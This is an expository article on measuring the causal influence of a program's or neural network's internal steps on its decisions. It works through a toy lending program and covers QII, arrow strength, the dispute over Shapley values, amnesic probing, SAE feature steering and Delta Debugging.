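# Measuring how much an internal step of a program or model influences its decisions

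## What does it mean for a part of a model to influence a decision?

A causal influence measure is a number for how much the output of a program or neural network would change if one of its internal steps had produced a different value. To measure this, researchers change one value inside the system, let the rest run, and compare the outputs. This helps them find out what a decision depended on, for example why a lending program approved an applicant or why a language model refused a request. The ideas come partly from the theory of causation, where philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long argued over what makes one event the cause of another, and partly from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by studying their internal parts.

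An *intermediate computation* is any value that a program or model computes between its input and its output. A *component* is the part whose influence someone wants to measure, which may be one line of a program or a large piece of a network. The *quantity of interest* is the number whose change the experimenter records, such as the probability of approval.

### A program as a graph

Take a small lending program. It receives an applicant's income and collateral and runs a few lines:

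```
m1 = income check        (1 = pass, 0 = fail)
m2 = collateral check    (1 = pass, 0 = fail)
m3 = m1                  (a log entry; nothing reads it)

Rule A:  approve = m1 OR m2
Rule B:  approve = m1 AND m2
```

The lender uses either rule A or rule B. An applicant passes each of the two checks with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The applicant we are studying passes both checks and gets the loan under either rule. The comparison applicant fails both and is denied the loan under either rule.

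We can draw the program as a graph in which each line is a node, with an arrow into it from each value that it reads. Arrows run from income to `m1`, from collateral to `m2`, and from both checks to the decision. Another arrow runs from `m1` to `m3`, and no arrow leaves `m3`. Every value except the inputs is a function of earlier values, so anyone who knows the inputs can work out the rest in order.

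Theorists of causation call such a graph, together with its functions, a structural causal model. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign in these models to an assignment in a programming language. If a model assigns the value Y + U to X, changing Y changes X, but forcing X to another value doesn't change Y. Halpern's standard example is a forest fire with two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either source is enough to start the fire, the fire variable is the maximum of the two source variables. If the wood is so wet that both are needed, the fire variable is the minimum. For values of 0 and 1, the maximum is OR and the minimum is AND, so the two versions of the example have the same structure as rules A and B.

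An *intervention* replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others alone. The usual notation for setting `m1` to 0 is do(m1 = 0). To carry it out for the applicant who passes both checks, we run the program as far as `m1`, replace the 1 that the income check returned with 0, and run the remaining lines as written. The applicant's income and `m2` stay the same, because neither depends on `m1`. The log entry `m3` becomes 0, because it copies `m1`, and the approval line uses the new value. Overwriting `m3` instead would leave `m1` at 1. This asymmetry distinguishes a causal model from a table of which values tend to occur together.

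These ideas also apply outside lending and to larger programs, including neural networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits Icard with the point that a causal model can represent any program or algorithm, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses one definition for both symbolic computations and neural networks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three functions applied in sequence. The first, $f_1$, turns the input into a list of internal values, or *activations*; $f_2$ turns that list into a second one; and $f_3$ turns the second list into the output. Setting one entry of the second list to zero is an intervention in the sense above, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ run normally, the experimenter overwrites the entry, and $f_3$ runs on the altered list. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023),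 in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a language model, write that "the compute graph is the causal graph". They add that treating a network as a causal model describes how its parts affect one another and implies nothing about whether the network can reason about causes.

### Why this is easier than in medicine

A doctor who gives a patient a drug can see what happens next, but not what would have happened to the same patient on the same day without it. Clinical trials compare groups, which gives an average effect but leaves the effect on any one patient uncertain. With a program, we can observe both outcomes by running it once on an applicant as normal, running it again on the same applicant with one value overwritten, and comparing the results.

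According to McGrath and colleagues, someone who studies a network is in almost the opposite position from the usual one in causal analysis. They know the causal model completely, including every parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can make long chains of interventions quickly. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) draws a similar contrast with the study of brains. Recordings from an artificial network have no measurement noise, and it is not unusual to record every neuron's response to millions of inputs. The network also stays the same between experiments and between laboratories. Researchers at different institutions can all study unit 447 of a particular layer in the image model InceptionV1, which the essay describes as a car detector, whereas neuroscientists working with different animals cannot study the same neuron.

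Repeating "the same run" takes some care in practice. Users of commercial language models often get different answers to the same question, even with settings that should remove all randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. When the batch is the same, the computation repeats exactly. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, for example, gave results identical to the last bit. So a researcher can repeat a run exactly if they have a copy of the model and control what else runs alongside it. A customer who uses the model through an interface generally can't, and also can't overwrite an activation.

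In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that a repeated run can support the claim that a different activation would have led the model to refuse a given prompt. This does not show that the same change would produce a refusal on the next prompt. They add that anyone making a "would have" claim must specify which variables stay fixed. That is easy to specify in the lending program, where everything that does not read the overwritten value, directly or through other steps, keeps its old value.

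Medicine has a list of parts with known jobs, such as the heart, which does the same job in every patient. Neural networks have no such list. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning, and researchers have not settled what the right unit of analysis is. The hard part is now deciding what to vary, rather than getting access.

### The parts of a transformer

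A *neuron* in an artificial network takes in many numbers and outputs one, which it passes to other neurons. A *layer* is a group of neurons, or of larger units, that work at the same stage. These two terms are mostly enough to describe older networks, but almost all current language models are *transformers*, which take a few more terms to describe.

A transformer first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an *attention* layer and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP. The attention layer lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions in the text but not later ones. It has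 several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each with its own way of selecting which positions to take information from. The MLP is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}^{l} + \mathrm{mlp}^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the vector at some position after block $l$. This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last block a final step converts it into one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and then into probabilities. One run gives a prediction for the next token only. To write a longer reply the model appends that token to the text and runs again, so a "decision" that takes a paragraph to express is really the product of many passes through the graph.

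The running sum is convenient for interventions because a head's output enters it as a separate term. An experimenter can delete that term or replace it with the term from a run on some other text (this replacement is called activation patching), and everything later reads the altered total. A head can also affect the answer both directly, because its term stays in the sum through to the final scores, and indirectly, because later heads and MLPs read the sum and may compute something different as a result.

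A component can be a part built into the architecture, such as a neuron, or a *direction in activation space*, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' values. Researchers often prefer directions because single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things.

### Four choices behind every score

Two careful researchers can measure the influence of the same head on the same behaviour, get different numbers, and both be right. An influence score depends on four decisions that the experimenter has to make: which component to overwrite, which quantity of interest to record, which inputs to average over, and which value to write in. Call the component C, the quantity Q, an input x and the replacement value c′. Many scores then have the form

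$$\text{influence of } C = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c'}\big[\,Q(x) - Q(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = c'))\,\big]$$

that is, the quantity in the normal run minus the quantity in the altered run, averaged over inputs and replacement values. With a single applicant and a single replacement value there is only one term to average.

The table shows the choices made in the lending program and in the experiments of McGrath and colleagues, who used a 7-billion-parameter language model.

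| Choice | Lending program | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component | `m1`, `m2` or `m3` | the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token |
| Quantity of interest | approval (1 or 0) | the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, relative to the average logit |
| Inputs | the applicant who passes both checks, or all applicants | 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays |
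| Replacement value | 0, as for the comparison applicant, or a random draw | the same layer's output on 15 other prompts |

The choice of components limits what we can find. Halpern observes that we can never identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer using a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, an experiment on whole layers cannot isolate the influence of a single attention head. McGrath and colleagues experimented on whole layers and said this was probably too coarse.

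The ranking of a model's components by influence can depend on whether influence is measured on the model's score or on the final decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score is above 0.5. A step that lowers an applicant's score from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision, while a step that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60 changes the score far more but doesn't change the decision.

Asiaee argues that a reported score is always an average over some population of inputs and some population of interventions, and that researchers should declare both. In one example, experiments swap a random selection of internal values between two runs. Swapping each value with probability 0.1 tests an explanation of the network under mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance. The two results measure different quantities, so neither should be read as a better estimate than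 the other.

### What "responsible" can mean

In the earlier example, the applicant passed both checks and got the loan. Was the income check responsible, or the collateral check, the log entry, or some combination? The answer may depend on whether the program used rule A or rule B. The record of the run doesn't show whether it does, because `m1`, `m2`, `m3` and the approval are all 1 under both rules.

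The word "responsible" is part of the trouble. Someone who calls a step responsible for a decision may mean that the decision depended on it, so that a different value at that step would have led to a different outcome. Lawyers use a similar idea in the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Interpretability researchers usually mean dependence too. McGrath and colleagues, for example, describe ablation, which removes a component's contribution, as a way to "attribute responsibility among different components". Influence measures are designed for claims about dependence, but they define it in quite different ways.

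Calling `m1` "the income check" is a different claim, about what function the step carries out. Overwriting `m1` can't confirm that claim. If the line actually tested years of employment but happened to return the same zeros and ones, every intervention on it would give the same result. This hardly matters for the lending program, because anyone can read the line in the source code. It matters more for a trained network, because nobody wrote its steps and the labels come from researchers.

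Joshi and colleagues consider a language model that refuses some requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, since something earlier in the network may drive both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but this doesn't make it *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute it to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

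Finally, "responsible" can mean that someone is to blame, which the facts about the graph can't establish on their own. Halpern describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no way of knowing about the side effect, the doctor may not be to blame. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows whose. Only one of them caused the death, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame in Halpern's account depends on what a person believed, or ought to have believed, before acting. (Halpern's separate term "degree of responsibility" measures dependence, not guilt.) A collateral check has no beliefs, so if the loan turns out badly, the candidates for blame are the people who chose rule A over rule B, set the threshold for collateral, or put the program into use without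 testing it. An influence score might show an investigator which line to ask them about, but finding out what they knew at the time requires other evidence.

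## Why is correlation with the decision not enough?

An investigator who has the lender's records but can't run the program can count how often applicants with each logged value were approved. Say the lender uses rule A, which approves anyone who passes either check. Every applicant whose log entry `m3` is 1 got the loan, compared with half of those whose entry is 0. So `m3` is a good predictor of approval, but no later line of the program uses it, so changing it never changes a decision.

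More records wouldn't help, because the log entry `m3` always equals `m1` in normal use, and any statistic computed from the records gives both the same score. To tell them apart, someone has to run the approval line with `m1` and `m3` set to different values.

### Redrawing one input

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, built a measure around this idea. They compute the quantity of interest, replace one input with a value drawn at random from that input's own distribution, rerun the system and compute the quantity again. The *Quantitative Input Influence*, or QII, of input i is the difference:

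$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

where $X$ stands for the original inputs and $X_{-i}U_i$ for the same inputs with the i-th one redrawn. The new value is independent of everything else about the applicant, which breaks any correlation between this input and the others. If the system never uses the input, its QII is exactly zero.

The definition does not specify the quantity of interest. One choice is the probability that redrawing an input reverses the decision, averaged over all applicants. Under rule A, redrawing `m1` can change the decision only for the half of applicants who failed the collateral check, and for them the new value differs from the old value half the time. So the average QII of `m1` is 1/4.

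| Value | Approval rate when it is 1 | Approval rate when it is 0 | Average QII |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m1` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| `m2` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| `m3` | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company that uses software to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions. An analyst sees that the system approves 20% of women and wants to know whether gender is the reason. Replacing each woman's gender with a random value leaves the number of women approved unchanged, but replacing lifting ability with a random value increases women's hiring by 20%. So the system holds women back through the lifting input, not the gender input. This distinction matters legally because a US employer accused of discrimination may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business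 necessity.

They then tried the measure on two real datasets. They used US census data to train classifiers to predict income, and a long-running survey of young Americans to train classifiers to predict whether someone had been arrested, in imitation of predictive policing. They trained each type of classifier twice, with and without gender as an input. The table gives the correlation between gender and the classifier's output, and the average QII of gender, for three of the four types they used.

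| Classifier and measure | Income, with gender | Income, without | Policing, with gender | Policing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Logistic regression: QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Support vector machine: correlation | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.260 |
| Support vector machine: QII | 0.044 | 0 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Random forest: correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.262 | 0.259 |
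| Random forest: QII | 0.012 | 0 | 0.109 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition of QII, so they are not evidence that it works. The experiment does show that correlation changes little when gender is removed from the inputs, and in one case it went up. The classifiers could still get much of the same information from other inputs, such as marital status. I find the columns with gender included more informative. The random forests' outputs correlate with gender about equally in the two datasets (0.218 and 0.262), yet the influence of gender is nine times as large in the policing dataset.

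A better test of QII is an experiment in which Datta and colleagues introduced the discrimination themselves. They assigned people random ZIP codes and, in a fraction of those codes, automatically gave everyone in the protected group a negative decision. As they raised that fraction, the measured influence of gender on the income classifier's decisions rose almost in proportion. In the policing data, drug history correlates with race, which would suggest that using it widens the gap between racial groups, but they report that the classifier's use of it narrowed the gap.

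All of this requires running the system on altered inputs. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier measure that can work from a fixed dataset. It counts how often pairs of people who differ in only one feature are classified differently. No two applicants in the lender's records differ in `m3` alone, so `m3` would score zero. But `m1` would also score zero, because `m3` always changes with it.

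### Cutting an arrow

Controlling for the other variables fails for the same reason. It measures how much knowing `m1` improves our prediction of approval when we already know everything else. Once we know `m3`, we know `m1`, so `m1` adds no information, even though the decision depends on `m1`. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) makes this objection to conditional mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable gives about another when a third is known.

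They propose treating each arrow in the causal graph as a wire that carries a value from one node to another. To measure the arrow from X to Y, they cut the wire and feed the loose end at Y with random values drawn from X's usual distribution. X itself keeps its real value, and anything else that reads X still receives it. The strength of the arrow is how far the joint distribution of all the variables moves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a single arrow this comes to

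$$\sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

where $z$ stands for the other values that Y reads. The top of the fraction is the probability of the outcome with the wire intact, and the bottom is its probability with the wire cut.

Under rule A, if the applicant passed the collateral check, cutting the arrow from `m1` to the decision changes nothing, because approval is certain either way. If the applicant failed it, cutting the arrow turns a certain outcome into a coin toss, which counts as 1 bit. Half of applicants fall into each group, so the arrow's strength is half a bit. The arrow from `m1` to the log entry has a strength of 1 bit, although the log entry has no effect on the decision. The measure scores an arrow by its effect on the node at its end, so someone interested in the decision has to look at arrows that lead to it.

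Janzing and Balduzzi's team explain the cut using the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. The strength of the arrow then measures how much each age group's infection risk under random distribution differs from its risk when people choose whether to get vaccinated.

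Comparing whole distributions catches effects that an average can miss. Suppose a lender approves applicants who pass exactly one of the two checks. Half of applicants get the loan whether `m1` is 0 or 1, so `m1` has zero correlation with approval. Yet overwriting `m1` with the other value reverses every decision, and the arrow has a strength of 1 bit. QII also detects this influence if the quantity of interest is the chance of a reversal, but not if it is the overall approval rate, which stays at one half when we redraw `m1`.

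A strength measured in bits doesn't show whether the income check helped or hurt anyone, and it averages over all applicants. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a version for one situation at a time, which measures how much an agent's choice of action changes what is likely to happen next. The strength also depends on how often the input varies. If 99% of applicants passed the income check, the strength of its arrow to the decision under rule B would fall from half a bit to about 0.04, although an applicant with good collateral would still be refused the loan for failing the check. *Quantifying causal influences* accepts this deliberately, on the grounds that the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data.

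### The dispute over correlated inputs

Both measures involve running a system on combinations of values that may never occur together. This is harmless in the lending program, because the approval line gives a definite answer for every combination. Whether it is acceptable in a trained model is disputed, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

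Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing an output among the inputs. The method requires estimating the model's output when only some inputs are known, so we have to choose how to fill in the rest. We can use values typical of people who share the known inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs, or draw values from the whole population, which breaks them.

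Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlations between inputs, using an example that fits our log entry. Suppose a lender approves on `m1` alone, and an applicant passes. The average applicant has a 1/2 chance of approval and this one is certain to be approved, so the method divides a difference of 1/2 between `m1` and its copy `m3`. If we respect the correlation, learning that `m3` is 1 tells us that `m1` is 1 too, and each gets 1/4. If we break it, `m3` gets 0 and `m1` gets the whole 1/2. In their view, the inputs are the causes of the program's output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so measuring an input's influence means measuring the effect of intervening on it. The original theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, called for respecting correlations, but the software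 broke them as a computational shortcut. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum conclude that breaking them is correct, contrary to the original theory.

They also ran simulations with linear models, in which breaking correlations came closer to the correct attribution. I don't think this adds much to the argument, because they defined the correct attribution for each input as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what breaking correlations gives for a linear model.

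The main objection to breaking correlations is that it forces a model to make predictions about impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy in a model that also includes gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They generated data from a known formula with ten inputs, in which two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and the same weight as three uncorrelated ones. They then trained models on 2,000 examples, shuffled each input in turn, and measured how much the error grew. Linear models gave the right ranking. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input with a larger weight, because shuffling had produced examples far from any in the training data, where these models had to extrapolate.

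Whether this is a fault depends on what we want to know. If a random forest relies on an irrelevant input when it guesses about an impossible case, that reliance is a true fact about the forest, though perhaps an unimportant one, since the case never arises. But it misleads anyone using the forest to learn which inputs matter in the world.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by restricting the replacements. One of their methods predicts an input from all the others, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and uses a transformation to keep the results within the range of the real data. The altered cases then look like the real ones if the correlations take a particular mathematical form. But the score measures only the information that an input does not share with the others. An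 input with an exact copy, such as `m1`, has no such information, so it would score zero even though the program depends on it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced up to ten of each hypothetical applicant's highest-ranked features with the average. Predicted risk fell much more when the ranking method broke correlations between features than when it respected them. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and rankings that respected correlations found more of the 40. A bank's customer wants to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist mostly wants to know about the genes and could have used any of several models. Respecting correlations can also expose a model that relies indirectly on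 a feature its designers left out. For example, the method gave some credit to body mass index in a mortality model trained without that feature.

The customer's problem is slightly harder than this, because changing one thing in real life often changes others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore makes the answer depend on how the inputs cause one another. If two inputs are correlated only because they share a common cause, the method gives the same answer as breaking the correlation. With other causal structures, the answer can differ.

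I think there is a strong case for breaking correlations when the question is which steps a program used, because any method that preserves them will attribute influence to the log entry that actually comes from the income check. However, some of the evidence then comes from states the system never reaches by itself.

### Probes and erasure

Researchers who study neural networks often face the log-entry problem. A common way to look for information inside a network is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read some property from the activations. If a probe can tell from a word's vector whether the word is a noun, the vector contains that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a probe would read the income check from `m3` with perfect accuracy, but that wouldn't show that `m3` influences the decision.

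Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a model uses a property by erasing that property from its vectors. They worked with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, removed from BERT's vectors the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

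| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

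Probes identify phrase boundaries accurately, while guessing is right less than 60% of the time, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with how much erasing a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample.

The sixth property, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, shows why the control matters. Erasing it required removing 738 directions and cut accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%.

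The erasure removes only what a linear probe can read, and BERT may have already used the phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. In the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. So the boundaries may matter a little when BERT has to predict a word from its context alone.

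### Features that respond and features that act

Current work often looks at components found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually label it by reading the texts that activate it most. One form of *steering* is to amplify a feature that activates on texts about a topic, such as cooking, to make the model talk about that topic, but this often works badly.

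*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) suggests that labels of this kind mix up two roles. The researchers project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to get a list of 20 tokens that the feature appears to promote. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far the listed tokens rise in the model's predictions.

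They scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it further made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

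Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the listed tokens. Discarding random features instead made no difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the same token list defines both the output score and success. AxBench, an outside benchmark, is a more independent check. At one layer of the larger model, Arad and colleagues' steering score rose from 0.29 without filtering to 0.55 with it. At a later layer, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.47. AxBench had reported 0.14 at that layer for the same general method, so most of the improvement from 0.14 to 0.47 came from something other than the filter. Asking the model in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

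Features for steering are usually chosen because their activations correlate best with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that these were not the best features to steer with across several tasks and steering methods. This may be partly because autoencoders often split one concept among several similar features, so picking only those with the highest correlations leaves out others that work about as well.

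### What correlation is still needed for

Correlation is still useful for finding out what a step represents. Interventions on `m1` show that approval depends on it, but we have to compare its values with applicants' incomes to find out that it tracks income. Similarly, we know that the layer 8 feature detects "primary" from the texts that activate it, and we couldn't have learned this from its output score. Amnesic probing also starts with a probe, because Elazar and colleagues had to find the directions that predict a property before they could erase it.

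Correlation also takes less compute to measure than influence does. Arad and colleagues could compute input scores for all features at once from a general collection of text, whereas each output score took a separate run of the model, and their autoencoders had about 16,000 features per layer. Using correlation to choose which features to intervene on would reduce the number of runs, but it can exclude features that influence the output. A researcher looking for ways to make the model write about hair would have excluded the feature in layer 22, because its input score was 0.

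## How is the influence of a step inside a program measured?

Redrawing an input shows whether a decision depends on it, but not which intermediate steps carried the effect. Programmers faced this problem long before anyone audited a lending model, because a program often crashes far from the line that contains the mistake. They can read every line and inspect every variable, but a large program may hold tens of thousands of values in memory when it fails.

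### Copying values between two runs

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, turns debugging into a series of interventions. His method needs two runs of the same program, one that fails and one that doesn't. It stops both runs at the same line, lists every value that differs between them, copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run, and lets that run continue to see whether it now fails. (Activation patching does much the same to a neural network.)

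Most of the differences don't matter, so a procedure called Delta Debugging narrows them down, much like a binary search. It starts by copying half of them. If the altered run fails, the cause is in that half, and the procedure discards the others. If the altered run passes, the copied values stay in place and the search continues among the rest. Mixing two runs can also cause behavior that neither run had, such as a crash in a different place. Zeller counts this as unresolved, and the procedure tries smaller groups, which keep the program closer to one of the original runs. The procedure ends with a passing run and a failing run that differ as little as possible, usually in one value.

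Zeller's main example is a crash in GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). Version 2.95.2 crashed on a short file containing the expression `z[0] + 1.0`, but compiled the file normally without the `+ 1.0`. He compared the two runs at three points.

| Where the runs stopped | Differences in memory | Tests needed | Difference that caused the crash |
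|---|---|---|---|
| Start of compilation | 1 | 0 | the name of the input file |
| While GCC optimised the code | 871 | 44 | an extra node for the addition |
| Shortly before the crash | 1,224 | 15 | a pointer that created a loop |

GCC stores the code it is compiling as a tree. The `+ 1.0` in the file added a node to this tree, a later step turned part of the tree into a loop, and GCC then followed the loop until it crashed. Zeller calls such a sequence a *cause-effect chain*. His software found this one automatically, given only the two input files and a test for the crash.

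In the middle comparison, the first test overwrote 436 values at once, and GCC stopped with an error about its own inconsistent state. But smaller groups soon gave runs that behaved normally. According to Zeller, the method works, surprising as that is, because the copied values come from a real run and so already fit together to some extent, and because the test is strict. An altered run counts as failing only if it crashes at the same place as the original, after the same sequence of function calls.

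The method can only find a value that exists in both runs and differs between them, so the choice of passing run limits which causes it can report. It also reports a single cause even when there are several. In our lending program, we can treat denial as the failure and copy values from the run of the applicant who failed both checks into the run of the applicant who passed both. Under rule B, copying `m1` = 0 produces a denial, so the search ends there and reports `m1`, although copying `m2` = 0 would also have produced one. Under rule A, copying `m1` = 0 changes nothing, so the search leaves it in place and copies `m2` = 0 as well. This produces the denial, and the search reports `m2`. If it had tried `m2` first, it would have reported `m1`. It doesn't report the log entry `m3` under either rule.

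### From a cause to a mistake

A cause of a crash isn't necessarily a mistake. Deleting `+ 1.0` from the file prevents the crash, as does removing the loop from the tree, but deleting `+ 1.0` doesn't fix GCC. Finding the mistake requires knowing which states the program was supposed to reach, and Zeller leaves that judgment to the programmer, since "the fault is in the eye of the beholder". An addition in the file should produce an addition node, but the tree should never contain a loop, so the mistake must lie between those two points. Further comparisons led to a few lines that rewrite (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. These lines used the same stored object for both copies of c instead of making a second one.

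Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, automate more of this search by looking for *cause transitions*, the moments when the cause of the failure shifts from one variable to another. In their example, a small sorting program receives the numbers 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. Before the program calls its sorting function, the failure depends on `argc`, a count of the words on the command line. Afterwards it depends on `a[2]`, a location in memory just past the end of the list, which happens to contain 0. The transition is at the call, which is also where the mistake is, because the call passes a list length of 3 when the list has two numbers. The 0 in `a[2]` is not an error, but the program should never have read it.

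To find these moments, Cleve and Zeller run Delta Debugging near the start of the run and again near the end. If the two searches yield different variables, they run it again halfway between, and they keep dividing the interval until they reach the line where the change occurs.

The test used a standard collection of seven C programs, between 170 and 560 lines long, with 129 usable versions that each contain one planted bug. The score is the share of the program that a programmer can skip when searching outwards from the reported lines. The baseline is the best earlier method, nearest neighbour, which compares the lines executed in a failing run with those executed in the most similar passing run. The last column of the table gives results for also using the program's dependencies to rule out lines that could not have played a part.

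| Share of failing runs in which | Nearest neighbour | Cause transitions | Cause transitions with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| the report names the exact bug | 0% | 4.65% | 5.43% |
| the programmer can skip at least 90% of the code | 16.51% | 26.36% | 35.66% |

According to the paper's abstract, cause transitions locate bugs twice as well as earlier methods, but this is true only of the last column. In about 45% of runs, every method left the programmer with at least 40% of the program to read. The score also assumes that the programmer recognises the bug on sight. But the test programs are very small, and Cleve and Zeller expect better results on larger programs that divide their work more clearly. In GCC, with 338,000 lines, the last transition was one dependency away from the faulty code. The faulty code itself could not be a transition because it ran only in the failing run, so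 there was nothing to compare it with. The analysis took about 12 hours, mainly because their software read GCC's memory through a slow debugger.

### Counting which lines run when tests fail

Statistical fault localisation involves no interventions, so it takes less work. Programmers record which parts of a program run in each passing and failing test, then use statistics to score how likely each part is to have caused the failures (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2019, *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*). Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) object that most of these scores measure correlation rather than causation.

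Suppose a faulty line runs in 40 of 100 tests and makes 20 of them fail. A harmless line further down the same branch runs in half of those 40 tests, for reasons unrelated to the fault.

| | Failures when the harmless line runs | Failures when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tests | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| The 40 tests that run the faulty line | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

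Across all the tests, failure is four times as common when the harmless line runs, but only because the program has to take the faulty branch to reach that line. Among tests that took that branch, failure is equally common whether or not the line runs.

Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) make this kind of correction systematically. They start with the program's dependence graph, which records which statements determine whether others run and which supply values that others use. They then apply the back-door criterion, a rule from causal inference for choosing which variables to hold constant so that the remaining association reflects a real effect. This justifies a linear model that estimates how much running a given statement changes the chance of failure. They report that the model significantly improved fault localisation.

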